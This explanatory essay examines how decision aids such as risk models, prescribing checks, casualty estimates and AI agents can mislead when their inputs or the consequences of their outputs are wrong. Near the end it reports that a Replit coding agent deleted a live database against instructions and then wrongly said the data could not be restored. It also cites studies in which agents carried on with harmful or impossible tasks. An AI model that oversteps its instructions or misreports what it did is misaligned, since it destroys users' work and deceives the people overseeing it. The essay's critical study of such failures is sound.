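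### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, who used the moon over Thule to argue that a proof cannot connect a program to the world, returned to the problem in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he describes reckoning as "the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at", and includes modern machine learning in it. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith does not think more computing power would turn reckoning into judgement. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world.

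Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) describes an idea from Smith's earlier work, that representation happens in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and total irrelevance. For example, the 70 kg on a chart refers to a patient who may be in another ward and may have lost weight since. Someone with judgement thinks the entry should match the patient's actual weight, and cares if it doesn't. Smith claims that a machine has no such stake in whether its representations are true, so the dosing program has nothing at risk if the patient actually weighs 50 kg.

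One objection is that checking should be judged by performance. A smoke alarm works without having a stake in the house. Similarly, if a model asks for a patient's weight whenever it is missing, the patient gets the right dose whether or not the model has a stake in the outcome. On this view, a stake matters only if it changes which errors get caught, which can be measured.

Some of the results fit Smith's description well. The models in the drug study could match the two names but still wrote that one was safer. Reasoning models wrote down doubts and then gave a confident answer. In these cases the models had the relevant information, but it did not control their output as it would for a pharmacist who cared whether the statement was true.

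The same studies also count against Smith. Training on three hundred examples raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals from 12 percent to 100 percent, presumably without giving it a stake in anything. Claude also got better at handling nonsense from one version to the next. These results suggest that the failures depended a good deal on what training rewarded, which developers can change. A defender of Smith could answer that several of these fixes just made models object more, to true claims as well as false ones. That was the case for Gemini with the cautious prompt, but GPT-4o did get better at telling true claims from false ones.

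Test results seem a better guide than Smith's argument to whether a hospital should use a model, provided that the tests include sound questions, questions with missing facts, and cases that nobody built the model to pass. Smith's argument is more useful as a reason to doubt that good results will carry over to untested situations. That doubt should count for more when an agent acts without waiting for someone to read its output. This doesn't mean that a person would do better. Physicians who care about their patients can still be misled by a language model's advice, because they may lack the time or knowledge to check its premises.

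## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

An aid with valid inputs can still mislead its users if acting on its output changes the outcome it forecasts. For example, when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because rain falls whether or not people bring umbrellas. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their other examples include forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices.

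### When retraining settles

Designers usually choose the model with the smallest average error on past cases and assume that future cases will come from the same source. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people act on the model. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ).

Companies often retrain a model when its accuracy slips. The rule for each round of retraining is:

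θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the smallest average error on cases from D(θₜ)

Suppose that 10 percent of a bank's borrowers default when nobody pays extra interest. Each percentage point of predicted default leads the bank to raise its rates, which pushes another half a percent of borrowers into default (invented figures):

actual default rate = 10 + ½ × predicted rate

The bank first predicts that no borrowers will default, but 10 percent do. It retrains the model to predict 10 percent and raises interest rates, and 15 percent default. The next model predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. Each increase is half the size of the one before, so the predictions approach 20 percent. A prediction of 20 percent would be correct, because 10 + ½ × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that predicts 20 percent here performatively stable, meaning that retraining would give the same model again.

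Any test on current borrowers will show that the final model is accurate, but it will not show that the default rate is twice what it would have been without the model.

Retraining settles here because a one-point rise in the prediction raises defaults by only half a point. If it raised them by a full point, each round would add another 10 points until everybody defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. Let γ be the least curvature of the error measure, and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Retraining converges on a single stable model if:

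ε < γ ÷ β

For the squared error of a predicted average, γ ÷ β is 1, and in the bank's case ε is ½. Retraining settles when people react weakly enough to changes in the model that each round changes it less than the round before.

If people's reactions push the outcome strongly away from the prediction, repeated retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts a clear run. The app predicts a clear road, so drivers crowd onto it and cause a jam. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear, and the predictions keep alternating forever.

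A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. In one of the paper's examples, two groups' outcomes move towards whatever the model predicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a model 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would repay their loans. For every percentage point that a group's prediction is above or below 50, its repayment rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction.

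| Model | Group A: predicted | Group A: actual | Group B: predicted | Group B: actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Smallest error | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 0.170 |

The model with the smallest error exaggerates the difference between the groups. Its predictions push the groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes it easier to predict whether an individual borrower will repay. A bank that cared only about error would therefore prefer this model, which cut group B's repayment rate from 30 to 20 percent.

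Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the smallest error are close when the reaction to the model is weak, but can be far apart when it is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be well calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still maximise that risk. These results all concern prediction error, not whether the borrowers are better off.

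### Police patrols and the urn model

Predictions can also distort the data by determining where people collect it. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police departments send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they discover, and the software then trains on those records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this cycle with an urn of coloured balls:

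1. The urn holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B, in proportion to past crime records.
2. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives in the urn model settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws, so patrols may not end up split equally. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

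If the rates differ even slightly, all the patrols eventually go to one place. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. In a simpler version of the model, each month's patrols are divided in proportion to the previous month's records. Equal patrols give B 52.4 percent of the records, which is its true share of the crime. But B then gets 52.4 percent of the patrols, and the extra visits produce more records, so its share rises to 54.8 percent. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth each month. After a year B has 76 percent of the patrols, and after two years 91 percent.

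The urn never discards a ball, so its mix of colors changes very slowly. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the ratio of black to red balls grows only as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. To get from an even split to nine to one, the police would need about 30 billion times as many records from B as they started with. No city would reach the limit this example describes. Runaway feedback is a practical danger mainly when software discards old data or when the recorded rates differ a lot.

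Both conditions held in the simulations. Ensign and colleagues used drug-crime data for Oakland, California, assembled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. The neighbourhood with the most records had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen one had 7. Estimates based on health surveys put drug use in the first only 56 percent above that in the second. In proportion to estimated use, the first neighbourhood should have received 61 percent of the patrols sent to the two, but in the simulation it received all of them. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls were removed.

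Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with 10 and 11 percent, the paper's formula gives B 53.6 percent of the patrols, when the correct share is 52.4 percent. This error is small, but the formula assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate.

The proposed correction is to drop some of the discovered records. Suppose that A and B have equal crime rates of 10 percent, and that in 100 days the officer visits A 90 times and B 10 times. The officer finds 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. The police then discard 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, in line with the patrols:

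- A: 9 × 0.1 = 0.9
- B: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The counts now match, as the crime rates do. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial program, without changing its internal workings. With the correction, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio over 300 simulated years, although they remained noisy.

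Real police data may not fit the model. The correction assumes that officers discover crimes in proportion to how many occur, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime records are skewed by area and type of offence. If officers record twice as many offences per visit in A as in B when the true rates are equal, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in A. The model also has only two neighbourhoods, treats all crimes alike, and leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, B's records might fall as patrols increase, which would counteract the loop. The Oakland results also come from simulations, so they do not establish how any department actually moved its officers. The urn model does show that records of discovered crime can't be used to measure crime unless somebody also knows where the police went.

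### Forecasts that steer treatment away

Doctors can use a forecast to decide who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy takes treatment away from the patients who benefit most.

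In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do. The policy of withholding radiotherapy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

The usual measure of such a model is AUROC, or AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died (a tie counts as half). The AUC rose from 0.60 before the policy to 0.70 after it, which makes the model look better, but it rose because the policy's harm widened the gap between the groups' outcomes.

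The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients with the worst forecasts. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 40 percent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 percent risk. Doctors give the first group a preventive drug that lowers their risk to 15 percent.

| Policy | Affected group before | Affected group after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withheld from patients with poor forecasts | 50 of 100 survive | 30 of 100 survive | 0.60 | 0.70 |
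| Preventive drug given to high-risk patients | 40 of 100 have heart attacks | 15 of 100 have heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the first model and switch off the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC indicate harm, but their rules require a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one, conditions that few hospitals meet.

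A calibration check would flag both examples, since the model predicted 50 percent survival and 30 percent survived in one, and it predicted 40 heart attacks and 15 occurred in the other. The hospital could not tell from the check whether the change was for better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. A hospital that required good calibration before and after introduction would therefore be selecting aids that don't change outcomes.

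Retraining removes even this warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant. The model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance, so this patient goes without it and dies. The model is then retrained on data that include this death, and its forecasts for later transplant patients get worse.

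Doctors made self-fulfilling forecasts long before they had software. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died even with treatment. Doctors can't tell from that patient's record which kind of forecast they made, so they can't learn from it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would help only if some patients with poor forecasts still received treatment, since otherwise there would be no unaffected outcomes to learn from.

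### Models that suffer from their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that successful prognostic models would become less accurate, because treatment would prevent the bad outcomes they predicted. Retraining can make this worse. Suppose the doctors in the heart-attack example give the drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 percent. The drug cuts the high-risk group's heart attack rate from 40 percent to 15 percent, and the retrained model predicts 15 percent. The doctors therefore stop the drug, the rate returns to 40 percent, and the next retrained model leads them to resume treatment. The predictions alternate as they did with the traffic app, but here patients go without a drug they need in every other round. The model should have estimated patients' risk without the drug, which requires a record of who took it.

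Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated such effects in intensive care. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after a single retraining, with the share of deaths it caught held at 90 percent. One aid can also spoil the data for another. A mortality model built after the hospital had introduced a kidney-injury model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.

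A vendor could too easily blame any disappointing result on its model's success in preventing the outcomes it predicted. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that figures like these might look different if use of the model had improved outcomes. That is possible in principle, but the effect would have to be implausibly large. If an aid flagged 80 of every 100 patients on course for sepsis, doctors would have to prevent sepsis in 70 of those 80 for the 20 missed patients to make up two-thirds of the remaining cases.

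### Why the effect needs a comparison

Suppose an aid flags 100 patients, doctors change their treatment as a result, and 30 of them die. If 50 would have died under ordinary care, the aid saved 20 lives, but if only 10 would have died, it caused 20 additional deaths. The hospital's records are identical in both cases because no patient receives both kinds of care. The number who would have died under ordinary care has to be estimated from similar patients whose doctors did not use the aid.

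Comparing this year's patients with last year's can mislead because staffing, drugs and the mix of patients also change from year to year. Comparing doctors who chose to use the aid with doctors who did not can mislead too, because those who chose it may be better doctors. Statistical methods can correct for such differences only if somebody has measured them. A randomised trial assigns the aid by chance, so in a large enough trial the two groups of patients differ systematically only in whether their doctors had the aid.

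A trial can randomise individual patients or whole groups. If it randomises patients, one doctor may see the aid's output for some patients and not others, and may apply what they learn from it to all of them. This makes the aid's effect look smaller. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer to randomise caregivers, so that only some have access to the aid.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also distinguishes accurate prediction from benefit to patients. An accurate forecast may arrive too late or repeat what the doctor already knows. Results for electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, differ by type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised trials, of which seven reported better outcomes for patients. Three randomised trials suggested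 less benefit and, in some groups, possible harm.

### The kidney-alert trial

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For half of the patients, an alert with a link for ordering tests popped up when a doctor or other prescriber opened the chart. For the rest, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

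The case for the alert seemed strong. Acute kidney injury affects about 15 percent of hospital patients, and staff record fewer than half of the cases. The ethics boards considered the risk so small that they waived patient consent.

The alerts changed what staff did. Staff documented the kidney injury in 70 percent of patients with alerts and 63 percent of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 and 34.8 percent, respectively. But within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients with alerts and 20.9 percent of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

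The deaths alone show how an average can conceal a possible harm:

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths this large about 3 times in 1,000. The death rate there two years before the trial was also 8.6 percent, so the rate in the group without alerts was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the estimated increase in risk from 82 to 58 percent.

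There is good reason for caution, though, because Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into a pair and a group of four in 15 ways, which makes a striking difference in one of the splits less surprising. Multiplying the 3 in 1,000 by 15, a crude correction, gives 4.5 percent, close to the 5 percent the researchers found when they tested for any variation among the six hospitals. They call the finding hypothesis generating and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

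They also failed to find a mechanism. Extra fluids can harm patients with failing kidneys, but fluids did not account for the deaths, and neither did the number of other alerts that staff received. Perhaps the alerts distracted staff from more important work or led them to act when no action was needed. Larger hospitals may have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes.

Very few of the alerts rested on bad data. Only 11 patients turned out never to have had the condition, after the laboratory corrected their creatinine measurements. The label "acute kidney injury" may have been a bigger problem. *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma* (Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen, 2021) cites a review that found 44 interpretations of the term in work on automated detection. About 95 percent of the studies used creatinine and ignored urine output, the other half of the standard definition.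 Wilson's alert also ignored urine output, because the hospitals' records of it were incomplete and inaccurate. A doctor cannot learn from the label which of several conditions the patient has, and these conditions may need different treatments.

The wider evidence on alerts is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts did not reduce deaths, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients. Patients with alerts also received more dialysis, perhaps because doctors caught more serious cases or because they treated some patients unnecessarily.

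A more specific alert may work better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested one for patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), the trial had more than 5,000 participants, doctors stopped more of the drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. That improvement calls for the same caution as the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, because both results came from only some of the patients in their trials.

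## Estimating the consequences of an action before it is taken

A trial measures an aid's effects after people have used it for a while. Some aids are also designed to estimate the effect of a single action before anyone takes it. For example, a doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know how the patient's outcome would differ between them. An accurate forecast isn't enough for this, because it describes what happens to similar patients under the care doctors usually give them.

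### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned readable rules from past cases, including a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

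If a hospital had used this rule to decide which patients to send home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the rule true. The figures below are invented.

| Patients | Deaths per 100 with usual care | Deaths per 100 if sent home | Deaths prevented by usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Without asthma | 11 | 14 | 3 |

A model trained on the hospital's records learns the death rates under usual care, so it ranks asthmatic patients as the safest to send home. The decision should depend on the number of deaths that care prevents, which is highest for the same patients. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

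P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.25

The word "do" marks an action the hospital takes, rather than something it only observes. If the hospital has hardly ever sent asthmatic patients home, it won't learn the 25 percent figure from more records of the same kind.

This error was in the data before anyone used a model, unlike the feedback that comes from retraining. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error, since those patients had received the same care. Whether it counts as an error depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths can assume that patients will receive the usual care.

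The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma too, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women did well because doctors treated them aggressively, a network might have learned that they were at low risk.

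Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model has this form:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each term is a graph that a doctor can inspect. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these conditions. He believes the network from the 1990s had also learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had found no rules about them.

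Another graph showed lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Doctors probably don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The missing result helps predict risk, but a hospital could not save lives by cancelling the test.

A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Deleting it removes a known mistake but doesn't supply the correct risk. In the invented example, the model would then score asthmatic patients much like everyone else, although a quarter of them would die at home. Someone has to estimate their actual risk from medical knowledge or from patients who received different care. Caruana and colleagues point out that varying patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

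### Prescribing checks

Prescribing software uses drug effects that pharmacists and doctors have written down in advance, so it doesn't need to learn them from a hospital's own records. The software takes the new order, the patient's current drugs and usually facts such as age, weight, allergies and kidney function. It looks up each combination in a table and displays a warning if it finds a match.

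Suppose a patient takes ten drugs and a doctor orders an eleventh. The software checks the ten pairs that include the new drug. If the patient already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the order is for aspirin, the table lists a risk of bleeding. A separate check adds up the daily dose of each ingredient. A patient who takes 1 gram of paracetamol four times a day, and a cold remedy with another half a gram four times a day, gets:

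4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 grams

The usual limit for adults is 4 grams. Neither product exceeds the limit by itself, so the check is useful only if it totals the dose of each ingredient across products.

The software cannot check a cold remedy that the patient bought at a supermarket and nobody recorded. Checking drugs in pairs can also understate the danger of larger combinations. For example, some blood-pressure drugs, taken with both a diuretic and a painkiller such as ibuprofen, can injure the kidneys more than any two of the three would. Adding an eleventh drug to a patient's list creates 45 new groups of three, and nobody has studied most such groups.

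A warning describes a hazard of giving the drug but doesn't estimate the harm of withholding it. It may be reasonable to combine warfarin with an antibiotic if the antibiotic is the best one for a dangerous infection and the doctor repeats the clotting test within days. The table doesn't contain the doctor's plan or the likely course of the infection. This check is good at catching a known danger that a busy doctor has forgotten, but it doesn't compare what would happen to this patient under each choice.

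### Estimates of civilian harm

Armed forces estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, and according to the ICRC study, many require approval from a higher level of command when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later edition, contains a method simple enough to work through by hand.

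An analyst first confirms that somebody has identified the target, then draws a hazard area around it. The initial radius is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If there are no civilians or protected buildings inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst repeats it with a more specific weapon, and then with a fuze that makes the bomb explode underground or inside the target, which shrinks the area. If civilian buildings still lie within it, the analyst estimates casualties for each one:

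casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table of building types, such as apartments, schools and hospitals, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors or close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people indoors in the outer part of the hazard area.

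Suppose the blast would affect 4,000 square feet of an apartment block in the outer part, and the table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1 by day (invented figures):

- Night: 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 4
- Day: 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1

If the operation's limit is 2, the analyst marks the target "day attack only". But if displaced families have moved into the block and there are really 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the same formula would give 10 casualties. Even with correct arithmetic, the analyst would have restricted the attack to a time when it would exceed the limit.

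The instruction allows for cultural practices and religious holidays that change who is present. Old observations are less useful when a city is in upheaval. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), who advise the ICRC, discuss the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, during the evacuation. The commander responsible for the region said that his forces "did not have the luxury of time" to study people's patterns of movement. Stewart and Hinds argue that reviewing older video faster would not have solved the problem, because the Taliban takeover had changed how people behaved. Observers would have had to wait for a new pattern to form before they could learn it.

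The ICRC study describes a tool that updates its estimate as people enter the blast area as theoretically possible. Such a tool would help, but it would still miss people its sensors could not detect, such as families indoors.

The estimate also depends on identifying the buildings correctly. According to a note in the Joint Chiefs' instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, an error that occurs before anyone applies the formula. The list of places that US forces must not strike had to be kept in MIDB, which also holds target records. An earlier edition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) warned that automated tools need accurate locations from that list. If the database records a school as part of a naval base, as it did at Minab, the list and the target file can share the error, and an analyst who compares them may not notice it.

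The method leaves out some physical effects because nobody can measure them consistently. These include secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off a weapons store. The method's tables also assume soft soil and rolling ground, and the danger can extend much further on flat, open terrain. Specialists can add estimates for chemical plumes or the flood from a broken dam.

Its casualty formula nevertheless has no term for what happens in the following weeks. If a night attack on an empty power station cuts off a hospital and the pumps that supply clean water, the formula can give zero. InterAction's *Building the Evidence Base* (2020) lists such later effects of military operations, including interrupted medical care, disease, hunger, lost livelihoods and displacement. According to the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL*, legal writing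 and practice increasingly require commanders to take reasonably foreseeable indirect harm into account. Harm becomes harder to foresee with each extra step between the attack and the injury, but a failure of the water supply after an attack on its only power station seems foreseeable enough, even if the number of deaths is very uncertain.

### Previews, simulations and world models

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or clicking links. It can check an action in several ways before taking it.

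The simplest way to estimate an action's consequences is to preview it. Before an agent deletes every file older than a year, it can run the command in a mode that only lists the files. The list is exact if nothing changes before the real run, but it doesn't show whether the payroll program will need one of those files next month.

A simulation can reveal more. If the agent deletes the files from a copy of the whole system and then runs the payroll program there, the failure appears without harming anyone. The test misses effects on anything outside the copy, such as a supplier's computer or a customer who receives an email. Simulations of people are even less reliable, because their designers must assume how people will respond. The ICRC study gives the example of planning software built on the assumption that whatever is bad for one side is good for the other, although some outcomes are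 bad for both.

A learned world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Yu Gu and colleagues (2024) used a language model this way for browsing websites. The model describes in words what each possible click would probably lead to and scores the results. The agent then takes the most promising step. Predicting the results is better than trying each click because some clicks, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

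Errors accumulate when a plan has many steps. If each prediction is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten predictions in a plan are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that checks the real screen after every step can correct its course, but only if the last step did no lasting damage.

Experiments suggest that agents often go ahead when they should stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 computer tasks in which carrying on was a mistake, because the context made the request harmful, the instructions were ambiguous, or the goal was contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, carried on anyway in 80.8 percent of cases on average. Instructing them to take more care reduced the rate, but the problem remained substantial.

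*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents with real browsers, files and messaging tools. In tasks where something unsafe could happen, agents behaved unsafely in 51.2 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and up to 72.7 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of the simulated users had bad intentions, so these rates include cases where an agent was willing to help cause harm as well as cases where it failed to foresee it. Both sets of tasks were also designed to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Newer models may do better.

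In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. Its output then stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. The agent also generated an explanation that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of the cause because a language model can generate a plausible confession whatever happened.

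Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This was probably a better remedy than asking the agent to predict more carefully, because an agent working in a separate database can damage only a copy of the data when it predicts wrongly.

### The frame problem

Every check described so far covers only consequences that somebody chose to include. Researchers have long found it difficult to make that choice by machine. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could prove what would follow from them. They found they also had to state what each action left unchanged. In their example, a person looks up a number in the directory and makes a telephone call. The proof fails without a statement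 that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

With n actions and m facts, a designer might need n × m such statements. A modest system with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need 100,000, nearly all of them like "painting the door does not move the table". McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact solutions, such as listing the only actions that can change each fact, but someone still has to know which actions those are.

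The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a broader version in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), with a story about three robots. Each robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The robot R1 works out that pulling a wagon out of a room will bring out the battery on it, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 has the information that a bomb is also on the wagon, but it does not infer that the bomb will come out too, and the bomb destroys the robot.

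The designers therefore build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about the turning of the wheels.

The designers then give R2D1 a way to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

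R2D1 fails because it examines each consequence to decide that it can be ignored. People rarely seem to do this. Someone who sees the wagon thinks of the bomb without considering the walls, and Dennett asked how any machine could do the same.

One reply is that learned models already identify the relevant consequences well enough. A language model that receives a description of the wagon will usually mention the bomb, and nobody has to write rules about wall colours. Its training has made some continuations much more likely than others, so it doesn't have to list the rest and reject them. On this view, the frame problem affected programs that reasoned by explicit proof, and engineers have bypassed it without solving it in logic.

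The reply is convincing about R1D1 and R2D1, because agents that book travel or repair software plainly don't spend their time proving that the walls will stay the same colour. It is less convincing about R1. Shayegani and colleagues describe agents that focused on how to carry out a request rather than whether to, and agents whose actions departed from their own written reasoning. An agent of the second kind could write down the relevant consequence and still act, much as R1 had the information about the bomb and still acted.

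Learning may still solve the problem despite this evidence. Training had mostly rewarded agents for finishing tasks, and penalising harmful side effects might improve them considerably. People also miss side effects, as the planners of the strike in Kabul did. But a model's ability to name a consequence when asked is a poor guide to whether it will consider it unprompted. A useful test would give an agent an ordinary task with a bomb on the wagon, leave the bomb out of the instructions, and record what the agent does.

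## How often human reviewers notice bad inputs

When software acts on a bad record or overlooks a consequence, the last safeguard is usually the reviewer. Take the dosing aid that recommends 350 mg for a patient whose recorded weight of 70 kg is four months old. A doctor will catch the error only if several things are true:

- The screen shows the weight and its date as well as the dose.
- The doctor has time to read them.
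- The doctor knows something about the patient that did not come from the aid, perhaps because the patient is in the room and looks thin.
- The doctor has a reason to look, since 350 mg is an ordinary dose.

Small lapses add up. Suppose a doctor opens the record 80 percent of the time, reads it attentively in 80 percent of those cases, recognises the contradiction in 80 percent of the cases that remain, and then overrules the aid in 80 percent (invented figures):

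0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

This doctor is fairly careful at every step and still catches only 41 percent of the errors.

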